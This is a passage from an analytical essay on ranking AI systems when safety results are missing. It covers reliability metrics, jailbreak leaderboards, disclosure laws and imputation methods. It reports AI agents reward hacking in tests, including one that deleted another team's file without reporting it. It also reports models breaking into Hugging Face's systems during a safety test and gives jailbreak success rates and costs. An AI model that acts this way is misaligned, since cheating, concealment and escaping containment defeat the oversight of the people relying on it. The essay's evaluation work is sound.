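An agent's average success rate also leaves out how predictably it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 12 metrics covering how consistently an agent behaves, how well it handles small changes, how well it predicts its own failures, and how much damage those failures do. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats.

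Accuracy can't replace their measure of consistent outcomes. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60 percent chance on every task, so its consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

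Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on a customer service benchmark and very small on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

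One of their results does support the redundancy argument. The most capable recent models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, such as the rule to check a customer's identity before opening an account. The result covers only 26 tasks, and an AI judge decided what counted as a violation, but it suggests that some careless errors become rarer as models improve.

Rare failures are harder to predict from any average, including the average on a harm test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment with 313 harmful requests. When each model answered each request once, all but one gave harmful answers to at most five requests (under 1.6 percent). Every model gave more harmful answers when the requests were repeated. Llama-3.2-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this was no longer true after 1,000 attempts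 at each request. If one run of a harm test can rank two models in the wrong order, a mathematics score is unlikely to rank them more reliably.

Redundancy is a stronger reason for dropping some capability metrics than for dropping harm metrics. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one underlying factor accounts for 79.4 percent of the variance in a set of capability scores for frontier models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one factor accounts for 47 percent of the variance across eight safety benchmarks, and three account for 77 percent. The two studies used different tests and models, so the comparison is rough. But a buyer who wants a shorter table would probably lose less by removing a fourth or fifth capability column than by removing the only one on jailbreaks.

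### Fairness

Suppose developers A and B each average 85 on capability. A also publishes a refusal score of 70, and B publishes no harm results. If the comparison gives capability and refusal equal weight and averages whatever each developer has published, A gets 77.5 and B gets 85, so publishing the refusal score lowers A's result by 7.5 points. Ignoring B's missing score has the same effect as giving B a refusal score of 85, its capability average.

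A's loss depends on its result. With a refusal score of 95, publishing would have raised A's average to 90. Publishing lowers a developer's average when the result is worse than the value the comparison implicitly gives to a missing result. The fairness objection is therefore correct about this way of averaging, and it matters most for bad results, which developers already have reason to hide.

Openness can also disadvantage a developer. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a developer that tries the request once has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it, while one that tries it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance. The more careful developer is therefore likely to report more failures from an equally safe model. Choosing a strict scorer has the same effect. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers judged between 12 and 97 percent of the same answers unsafe. Developers that publish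 more also tend to receive more criticism. Reed and colleagues could assess only companies whose reports had enough detail, which excluded some competitors that had published too little or had no report for their flagship model.

Dropping harm metrics protects A from losing points, but it gives the same protection to a developer that hides a worse score. It is also unfair to a developer with good results, because those results earn no credit under the strict rule if even one competitor doesn't publish its own.

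A comparison can keep the metric without penalizing openness if a blank never counts for more than the result a developer might publish. One way to ensure this is to set a minimum standard, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest for companies deciding whether to deploy an agent. If the standard is a refusal score of 90, A doesn't meet it with a score of 70, and B doesn't meet it without a published score. A is no worse off than if its developer had published nothing, and either system can qualify with a published score of at least 90. Filling blanks with a low score works similarly, although the ranking then depends on how low that score is.

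A minimum standard also prevents a high capability score from making up for a serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 on three other measures and causes severe harm in 1 percent of tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. It averages 0.7725 across the four measures, while an otherwise identical agent that never causes harm averages 0.775, a difference almost nobody would notice in a ranking. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score has a similar weakness, because it multiplies how often violations happen by how severe they are. An agent with minor violations in 4 percent of tasks also scores 0.99, so a buyer needs to see frequency and severity separately.

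A strict standard can be hard on a small developer that can't afford to run the test. That developer should be able to qualify through an outside test. If an outsider tests every model the same way, no developer can gain by not reporting results. Until such results exist, the table should list the number of attempts and the scorer beside each harm result, because otherwise a developer that looked harder for failures will seem to have a more dangerous model.

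## Obtaining the missing results

Suppose a buyer is comparing seven systems and finds refusal scores for only three of them. Running one test on all seven is safer than testing only the other four, because the buyer's prompts and scorer would differ from the developers', and either can change a score considerably. Governments could instead require developers to publish scores. So far, outside testers have done much more than governments to produce comparable harm results, although they mostly test the same few harms.

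### One test for every system

A single group of testers can fill many of the gaps. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, from Stanford University's HELM project, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models on a core set of 16 scenarios, such as answering questions and summarizing news articles. Before their study, the average model had results on 17.9 percent of these scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. The study raised the average to 96 percent.

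"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" scored models' answers on seven metrics, including accuracy, fairness, bias and toxicity. It could apply them in 98 of the 112 possible combinations of metric and scenario. Because one team scored every model's answers, no developer could remove toxicity from the comparison by withholding its own score.

Some harm tests cost little to run. A tester who sends a model 500 harmful requests, five times each, and gets answers of 1,000 tokens uses 2.5 million output tokens, which cost $100 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million. Using fewer requests saves little money and can hide a real difference between models. If two models refuse 97 and 94 percent of 500 different requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so the gap is just large enough to detect. With 100 requests, the margin is 5.7 points, which is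 too wide to detect the same gap. Tests of agents cost far more, since the tester has to build a simulated workplace and a single task can take many steps.

### Attempts to get around safeguards

Several outside groups now test how well models resist jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, started with a more general safety test before testing jailbreak resistance. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) defined 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven, and covered only one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The later version, AILuminate, covers 12 categories and has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons keeps the official test set private and publishes a separate practice set. A group of AI models scores the answers, and each system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

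MLCommons added a full jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, took 264 harmful prompts, 24 from each of 11 hazard categories, and gave them to eight models. They then gave the models the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of acceptable answers to plain prompts − share of acceptable answers to rewritten prompts

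Rewriting the prompts as jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smaller models, which rose by about 21 points on average. If all eight models count equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been about −0.5 points, so the jailbreaks made them no less safe overall. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts than to the plain ones.

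That isn't necessarily a sign of good safeguards. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless, or may fail to understand the rewritten prompt. They also found that the AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. For many buyers, though, the main limitation is that the benchmark covers only eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and has no results for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

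In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading commercial models. A jailbreak counted as reliable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a reliable jailbreak |
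|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for hacking alone |

The difference between the top two models and the bottom two is too large to be an accident of scoring. But the $14,000 figure is a lower limit, so the results can't show which of the top two is safer. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many reliable jailbreaks. Results like these go out of date quickly, since all four developers had released newer models by early December.

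Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, takes a third approach and measures how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Its public website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has results for 54 models on requests for help with chemical weapons and for 54 on biological weapons. On the chemical test, 1.4 percent of attempts succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try many times, which raises their chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how risk grows with repetition.

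Outside testing can also supply results that developers rarely publish. Of the seven models in the latest AI Index, only GPT-5.2 had a published result on StrongREJECT. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, ran StrongREJECT on models from many developers, using 31 jailbreak methods. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, 40 percent of the models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60, where a higher score means stronger safeguards. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

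### Harmless requests and the conduct of agents

To avoid rewarding models that refuse everything, Artificial Analysis built its safety index around pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 1, 2026) describes a score that combines the rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusal rate. If the refusal rate counted double, a model that refused every harmful request but also half of the harmless ones would score (2 × 100 + 50) / 3, or 83. A model that handled 95 percent of each kind correctly would score 95.

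The index uses five sets of tests, one of which checks whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety filters. The open-weight scores therefore reflect what a determined attacker could do, since anyone can download such a model and run it without a filter. They are less useful to a company that plans to add its own filter, because its product may behave more safely than the score suggests.

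Refusal tests also don't show how a model behaves on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on the same day, covers this with a test of reward hacking, or cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

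| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the last two is clear. Google's three versions also differ greatly from one another, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a developer's reputation applies to every model it sells.

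A low rate of cheating doesn't imply that a model resists prompt injection either. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test. A single harm column would have been misleading about them, whichever of the two tests it used.

### How far the testers agree

Testers with different methods agree fairly well about which developers have the strongest safeguards against misuse. Claude and GPT models did best in FAR.AI's tests, in Concordia AI's, and in the index described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, which covers 18 models from nine developers. The index uses questions from 19 public benchmarks, rewritten and sometimes set in simulated workplaces so that models can't just repeat answers from their training data. Averaged over four kinds of risk, Anthropic scored 73.5 out of 100, OpenAI 67.5, xAI 59.6 and Google 50.9.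 Mistral came last with 17.9.

The two sets of results agree much less about the other developers. xAI scored higher than Google on all four risks in this index, but Grok was easier to break than Gemini in FAR.AI's tests. Hacking was Grok's weakest domain in those tests, while xAI's hacking score in the index was 71.2, second to Anthropic's 73.3. The model versions may have differed, and so did the methods. FAR.AI searched for weaknesses with several hundred thousand prompts, whereas the index gave each model a fixed set of questions. A long search can find a weakness even in a model that refuses nearly every request.

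How testers summarize their results matters as well. When the index counts only a model's worst answer to each question instead of the average, scores fall by 14 to 37 points. Its website lets readers choose between the two and also lets them decide how much a model's capability should count, using this formula:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is capability on a scale of 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. Capability lowers the result because a more capable model can do more damage if its safeguards fail. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 70, and model B has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 30. With no weight on capability, A leads by 80 to 60. With a weight of one half, B leads by 65 to 49. A buyer who already has a capability column should set *w* to zero, or capability will count for the model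 in one column and against it in another.

### Outside testers leave gaps too

An outside evaluator's table can still have many empty cells. Gray Swan reports on 78 models across 17 benchmarks, but only 54 of the models have results on its chemical test and only 20 on its test of cheating. It lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. If each result comes from a different benchmark, the two models share at most eight benchmarks, and comparing them only on those would leave out at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's results.

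These blanks are less suspicious than a developer's. Gray Swan promises to publish every result, so a gap most likely means it hasn't run the test. It sells private evaluations to developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal.

Outside testers also narrow the range of harms before they start, as Artificial Analysis did with its safety index. The firm worked with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies on a list of risks that businesses face, with 15 examples across five areas. The index tests only four of the 15: hacking, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add them later.

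The evidence on comparability partly supports this choice. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, results from separate benchmarks agreed much less on privacy and hate than on fraud, so a single score for privacy or hate could seem more precise than it is. Starting with harms that almost everyone condemns also makes it harder for a developer to dispute a bad result.

The list postpones sycophancy and dark patterns (manipulative design), but Gray Swan already publishes results on both, so these harms can be tested even though it is difficult. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, has a rate of 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns. Buyers may disagree with the scoring, but they can compare models under the same rules. Some companies that helped with the list, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also develop models, so they have an interest in which harms come first.

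The choice of subjects matters most to buyers whose main risks are not on the short list. For example, an employer that uses AI to screen job applications has much more reason to worry about bias than about chemical weapons. The next table shows which subjects have their own category in five current projects.

| Subject | MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | FAR.AI leaderboard | Artificial Analysis index | Systemic Risk Index (18 models) | Gray Swan tracker |
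|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy or data protection | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Hate only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Energy use | No | No | No | No | No |
| Labor conditions | No | No | No | No | No |

All five projects test for help with weapons, while only Gray Swan has a category for bias. The Grok 4.1 card has the same emphasis. A comparison that kept only the harms all five cover would therefore have a harm column about weapons but none about bias. Readers may also overlook what a safety score leaves out. When 21 people tried the Systemic Risk Index's website, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

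### What outsiders cannot test

The last two rows of the table are empty for a different reason. Outsiders need the developer's help to measure the energy used in training or the conditions of data workers. Anyone with suitable hardware can measure the energy an open-weight model uses to answer questions. For a commercial model, outsiders have to estimate even that, because they don't know which machines it runs on.

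Harms that depend on how people use a product over time are also harder for outsiders to study. A developer can search its logs for users who became dependent on a chatbot or received dangerous medical advice, while outside testers have to invent such conversations. Some companies now let outside evaluators work on site, which may give them access to more of this information.

Time and money limit even the tests that outsiders can run. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that tests of hacking skill are becoming too expensive because larger tests need more computation. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. A small nonprofit repeating such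 a test would need to prevent its own agents from escaping.

A buyer can work around some of these limits by testing after release and on a smaller scale. If an outside group has tested every system on the shortlist, the buyer can use its results. If it has tested all but one, and its prompts and scorer are public, the buyer can run the test on the remaining system and rerun it on one of the others to check that the score matches the group's. Otherwise, the buyer must test every system, preferably on requests that resemble the intended use.

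### What the law requires developers to disclose

Some results can come only from developers, and several governments now require them to disclose part of what they know. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all cover the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025, the EU also published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act.

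| Law | Applies from | What developers must publish | What they must give the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from using models internally |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Largely the same as in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2, 2025 | A summary of training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to manage risk | Under the code, a full safety report on each model that poses systemic risk; technical documentation on request |

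California's law comes closest to requiring what a buyer needs. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that releases a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. It must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The company can put this in its system card, where someone compiling a comparison would already look.

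The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A developer can comply without publishing anything on bias, privacy or false statements. It can also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Smaller companies with models of this size have to publish only basic facts, such as intended uses and supported languages.

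In the EU, regulators get more information than the public does. Signatories of the code send a detailed report on each of their riskiest models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The AI Office can also request technical documentation, which includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Outsiders can't measure this, and buyers have no right to see it. The code is voluntary, and when it came out, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, although the Act applies to both companies.

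### Comparable results or more text

These laws specify which risks to assess but not which test to use. Suppose one developer reports that a panel of biologists found its model of little help to an amateur, and another reports a score of 44 percent on a virology test. Both could satisfy California's law, but nobody could tell from their reports which model is more dangerous. Someone using the three-level coding would mark the first result as "mentioned" unless the developer also described what the panel did and found.

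*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* identifies the same problem in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them. The code of practice names four kinds of risk but doesn't specify benchmarks for them, so the index's creators had to decide which benchmarks provide evidence about each one. They accept that reasonable experts might choose others. By comparison, the US government prescribes how car makers measure fuel economy, including the speeds at which the car runs, which is why buyers can compare two cars' figures.

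Early evidence suggests that the rules have done more to make companies' documents fuller than to make their results comparable. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. But some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds for unacceptable risk, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. This evidence covers only frameworks, which describe what a company plans to do, and the reports that accompany new models may contain more results. Even those results would be comparable only if companies ran the same tests in the same way, as the different versions of the Virology Capabilities Test showed.

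Disclosure laws can still make a blank more informative. A company that must assess a risk and publish a summary of the results can't pretend it has no results, as sellers with bad news do in Dye's theory. This works only if buyers treat silence as a bad sign, and only for the risks the law covers. For bias, privacy and most other everyday harms, a developer in California can still leave the cell blank without saying whether it ran a test.

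## Choosing what to do with results that stay missing

Outside tests and disclosure laws fill in some missing results, but others will remain, and whoever compiles a ranking has to decide how to count them. Even ignoring them changes the scores. The invented table below shows how much this choice matters. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every column.

| System | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Refusal | Privacy | Truthfulness |
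|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 86 | 80 | – | 75 |
| B | 88 | 86 | 84 | 90 | 85 | 88 |
| C | 92 | 90 | 91 | – | – | – |
| D | 80 | 82 | 78 | – | 92 | 90 |

All 12 capability results are there, but only seven of the 12 harm results. If all the metrics in use count equally, five common treatments give these overall scores:

| Treatment | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
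| Shared metrics only | 88 | 86 | 91 | 80 | C, A, B, D |
| Blanks count as zero | 69.8 | 86.8 | 45.5 | 70.3 | B, D, A, C |
| Average of published results | 83.8 | 86.8 | 91 | 84.4 | C, B, D, A |
| Blanks filled with the metric's average | 84.6 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 84.5 | C, B, A, D |
| Bounds | 69.8–86.5 | 86.8 | 45.5–95.5 | 70.3–87.0 | Only "B beats A" is certain |

System C, whose developer published nothing about harm, comes first under three treatments and last under another.

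### Keeping only shared metrics

The strict shared-metrics rule gives harm a weight of zero. The resulting order is right only if the harm results would not have changed it, or if the reader does not care about harm. The rule favors C and also A, which has the lowest published scores for both refusal and truthfulness. A ranks above B because it scores two points higher on each capability metric, even though it scores 10 and 13 points lower on those two harm metrics. The rule also rewards developers for withholding bad results.

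The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to combining several measures into one score, written mainly for people who rank countries. It advises them to start from what they want to measure, not from which data are available. It also cautions against giving more weight to data with broad coverage, because this penalizes whatever is harder to measure. The shared-metrics rule is the extreme case, since it gives no weight to any metric without full coverage.

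The rule works for comparing systems on capability alone, provided the ranking is titled as a capability ranking. The loose form of the rule would also keep truthfulness, which three of the four developers report, but C's result would still be missing.

### Counting a blank as zero

Scoring a missing result as zero gives it the worst possible score. This favors B, the only system with a complete set of results, and gives developers a strong reason to publish, because even a poor score beats zero. It may also tempt them to publish a token result from an easy version of the test.

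The main drawback of scoring missing results as zero is that the score no longer describes the system. D has the best published results for privacy and truthfulness, but one missing result puts it 16.5 points behind B. A reader who takes D's score of 70.3 as a measure of its quality will be badly misled. Zeros therefore work best in a measure of disclosure, or in a purchase where the buyer has told every bidder in advance which results to supply and has offered an outside test to those that can't afford their own.

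Zero may also be lower than any real system would score. On a multiple-choice test with three options, random guessing scores about 33 percent. A compiler who wants to penalize missing results could use that figure, or the score of a model without safeguards.

Working out how much the choice matters is better still. If every blank in the table gets the same score, *f*, then C's overall score is (273 + 3*f*) / 6 and B's is 521/6, or 86.8. C overtakes A when *f* passes 73, D at 74.5, and B at 82.7. B therefore stays first unless C's three missing harm scores would average more than 82.7, and a reader may have evidence about those scores from outside tests or from C's earlier versions.

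### Averaging what each developer published

Averaging only the published results has the same effect as filling each blank with the system's own average, so *Step 3 (Part II): Missing data*, a set of Joint Research Centre training slides (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2019), calls it "shadow imputation". C's three blanks in effect become scores of 91, higher than any published harm score except D's 92 for privacy.

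This treatment also makes the score measure different things for different systems. Harm makes up half of B's score, 40 percent of A's and D's, and none of C's. If A's developer had published neither of its harm results, A would have scored 88 instead of 83.8. D's developer had an incentive to publish, because its good harm results raised D's score from 80 to 84.4.

A partial remedy is to average capability and harm separately and combine them only for systems that have both. B then scores 86.8, D 85.5 and A 82.8, and C gets no overall score. Domínguez-Torreiro goes further and recommends leaving out any unit with valid data for less than 65 to 75 percent of the indicators, both within each dimension and across the whole table. A and D each have two of three harm results, or 67 percent, so they qualify at a threshold of 65 percent, but a threshold of 75 percent would leave only B in the ranking.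 The compiler should therefore set the threshold before looking at the scores.

With such a threshold, averaging published results is reasonable when the table has a few scattered blanks and the metrics within each kind are about equally hard. It is a poor choice when one developer has left out a whole kind of metric.

### Estimating the missing results

Imputation means filling a blank with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the average of other systems' scores on the same metric, which gives C scores of 85 for refusal, 88.5 for privacy and 84.3 for truthfulness. This assumes that systems without published results are about as good as those with them. If developers tend to hide bad results, the estimates are too high.

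Filling gaps with an average also rewards developers for hiding low scores. Suppose A's developer withdraws its truthfulness score of 75. The average of the remaining two scores is 89, so A now gets 89 for truthfulness. Its overall score rises from 84.6 to 86.9, just enough to overtake B.

#### Predicting scores from other scores

More advanced methods predict a missing score from the system's other results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found only 23.3 percent of the possible results. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model and each benchmark with two numbers chosen to fit the known scores. When they hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. For 27 newly released models, they predicted scores from older data and five of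 each model's own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points.

That is accurate enough to help someone decide whether a test is worth running, which is the use Zeng and Papailiopoulos intend. It is less helpful for ranking A and B, which are two points apart on every capability metric. The known scores are also mostly for mathematics, coding, knowledge and agent tasks. Since capability predicts many harms poorly, predictions of a missing refusal or privacy score may be less accurate.

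Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, predict missing scores from models' answers as well as their known scores. Their method can compare two models that answered similar questions, even if they never answered the same ones. In Every Eval Ever, a shared store of results for 165 models, 59 percent of model pairs have no benchmark in common, so the strict shared-metrics rule would leave nothing to compare for those pairs. In a test on 45 of the models, the average error for missing scores was 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 for a method that used scores alone. On a second collection of tests, the two methods were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.5 points. A compiler who has only system cards can't use the method, because the cards don't include the models' answers.

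These methods also need many more systems than a buyer usually compares. In the invented table, only A and B have refusal scores. A straight line through those two scores, plotted against average capability, predicts a score of 120 out of 100 for D. In a real case from Domínguez-Torreiro's slides, a standard method estimated a score of −26 on a scale from 0 to 100.

#### Checking the estimates

The OECD suggests testing imputation methods by deleting some known results, estimating them with each method and measuring the errors. This can expose a bad method, but it can't show that any method works on withheld results, because the test uses only published ones.

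Multiple imputation addresses part of the uncertainty. The compiler fills the table *N* times, drawing different plausible values for the blanks, and calculates the scores each time. The total variance of a score is

total variance = *V* + (1 + 1/*N*) × *B*

where *V* is the average variance within each completed table and *B* is the variance between the tables. The compiler can also report how often each system came first. But if all the draws assume that silent developers are as good as the others, every completed table has the same bias.

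Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, makes this objection to imputation in general, and calls the method's appeal "the allure of making stuff up." *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski, 2022) shows that even in a very large sample, an average calculated from imputed data is right only if the imputed values have the same average as the missing ones. Nobody can check this from the published data.

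Imputation is most defensible when few values are missing and the compiler knows the gaps are unrelated to the results, as when an outside tester hasn't yet reached a model. Domínguez-Torreiro says it is often unreliable when more than 40 percent of the values are missing. The compiler should apply that limit to each kind of metric separately, because the invented table is missing 21 percent of its values overall but 42 percent of its harm values. In the latest AI Index tables, 87 percent of the harm results were missing.

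### Ranking by place

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems without estimating their missing scores. For each metric, the method lists every order of the systems that agrees with the published results, and treats these orders as equally likely. If B beats A on refusal and C has no result, C could be first, second or third, so it has a one-third chance of beating B and a two-thirds chance of beating A. A system's points on a metric are the expected number of systems it beats. Adding the points across metrics is a form of the Borda count, a voting method in which each place on a ballot is worth a fixed number of points.

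The method has an advantage when metrics use different scales, because stretching one scale doesn't change any system's rank. Himmi and colleagues tested it on several collections of language benchmarks by deleting scores at random and comparing the new ranking with the original. The method's rankings stayed closer to the original than those produced by averaging the remaining scores, especially when 5 to 40 percent of the scores were missing. The correlations between the two methods' rankings were only 0.17 to 0.36, so the choice of method often changes the ranking.

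Random deletion is a fair test for results missing because of cost or technical failure, but not for results that developers chose to hide. In the invented table, the method gives C 13.5 points, A 8.4, B 7.5 and D 6.6. A blank always earns 1.5 points here, the same as a middle rank, so it helps any system that would have ranked lower. A's privacy score is missing, and if its developer had published any score below B's 85, B would have led A by 8.3 points to 7.2.

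Comparing places also ignores the size of each difference, so A's three narrow wins on capability count for more than B's two large wins on harm. Six metrics are also too few for much confidence. Himmi and colleagues give a margin of error of √(−ln δ / (2*z*)) for the share of metrics on which one system beats another, where *z* is the number of metrics on which both have results and δ is the accepted chance of error. With five shared metrics and a 10 percent chance of error, the margin is 0.48. By this standard, the method can't confidently rank any pair of systems in the table. It is better suited to large collections of tests that are scored on different scales and have some results missing by accident.

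### Reporting bounds

Bounds show what the published results establish without any guess about the others. The lower bound fills every blank with the lowest possible score, and the upper bound fills it with the highest. If *w* is the share of the total weight on metrics with no result, then on a scale from 0 to 100

upper bound = lower bound + 100*w*

A lacks one result out of six, so its bounds are 16.7 points apart. C lacks three, so its bounds are 50 points apart.

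*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the idea of using bounds to three statisticians who proposed something similar for surveys in 1954. One of them, William Cochran, later decided that the bounds were too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about the bounds Manski developed for treatment effects, which often can't show whether a treatment helps or harms. The complaint also applies to AI, because with 87 percent of the harm results missing, the bounds on an average harm score for the AI Index's models would be 87 points apart on average on a 100-point scale.

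Manski replies that wide bounds are an honest account of weak evidence, and that the remedy is to add assumptions openly. He calls the cost of doing so "the Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. For the invented table, the compiler could report this:

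| Assumption about each missing harm result | A | B | C | D | What is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could be anything from 0 to 100 | 69.8–86.5 | 86.8 | 45.5–95.5 | 70.3–87.0 | B beats A |
| It is no better than the average published score | 69.8–84.6 | 86.8 | 45.5–88.5 | 70.3–84.5 | B beats A and D |
| It is no better than the worst published score | 69.8–84.0 | 86.8 | 45.5–85.5 | 70.3–83.7 | B is first |

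The second row's upper bounds are the scores from filling blanks with metric averages. So if a missing result is never better than the metric's average, filling blanks this way gives each system the highest score it could have. The third row's assumption is close to the inference that Milgrom's buyers make from a salesman's silence. It is a strong assumption, but readers who reject it can use one of the other rows.

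Knowing why a result is missing can also help narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because the person had moved. Treating those cases as unrelated to HIV status narrowed the bounds without any assumption about the other missing cases. A compiler who knows that D's refusal result is missing because an outside tester has a backlog could fill that blank with the average of 85, which would put D at 84.5, below B. C's unexplained blanks would keep their full range.

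#### Choosing a system from bounds

A buyer has to choose one system even if the bounds overlap. When a single figure is necessary, Manski suggests the midpoint of the bounds because it minimizes the largest possible error. Using the midpoint is the same as filling every blank with 50, and it ranks the systems B, D, A, C.

Manski discusses minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. B could fall at most 8.7 points short of the best system, which would happen if C's missing results were all perfect. The largest possible shortfall is 25.2 points for D, 25.7 for A and 41.5 for C. B is therefore the cautious choice for a buyer, although it may not be the best system.

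Bounds suit high-stakes decisions and missing results that nobody can explain. They give developers less reason to leave results unreported, though a developer can still benefit from doing so if its customers look only at the upper bound.

### Deciding what harm is worth

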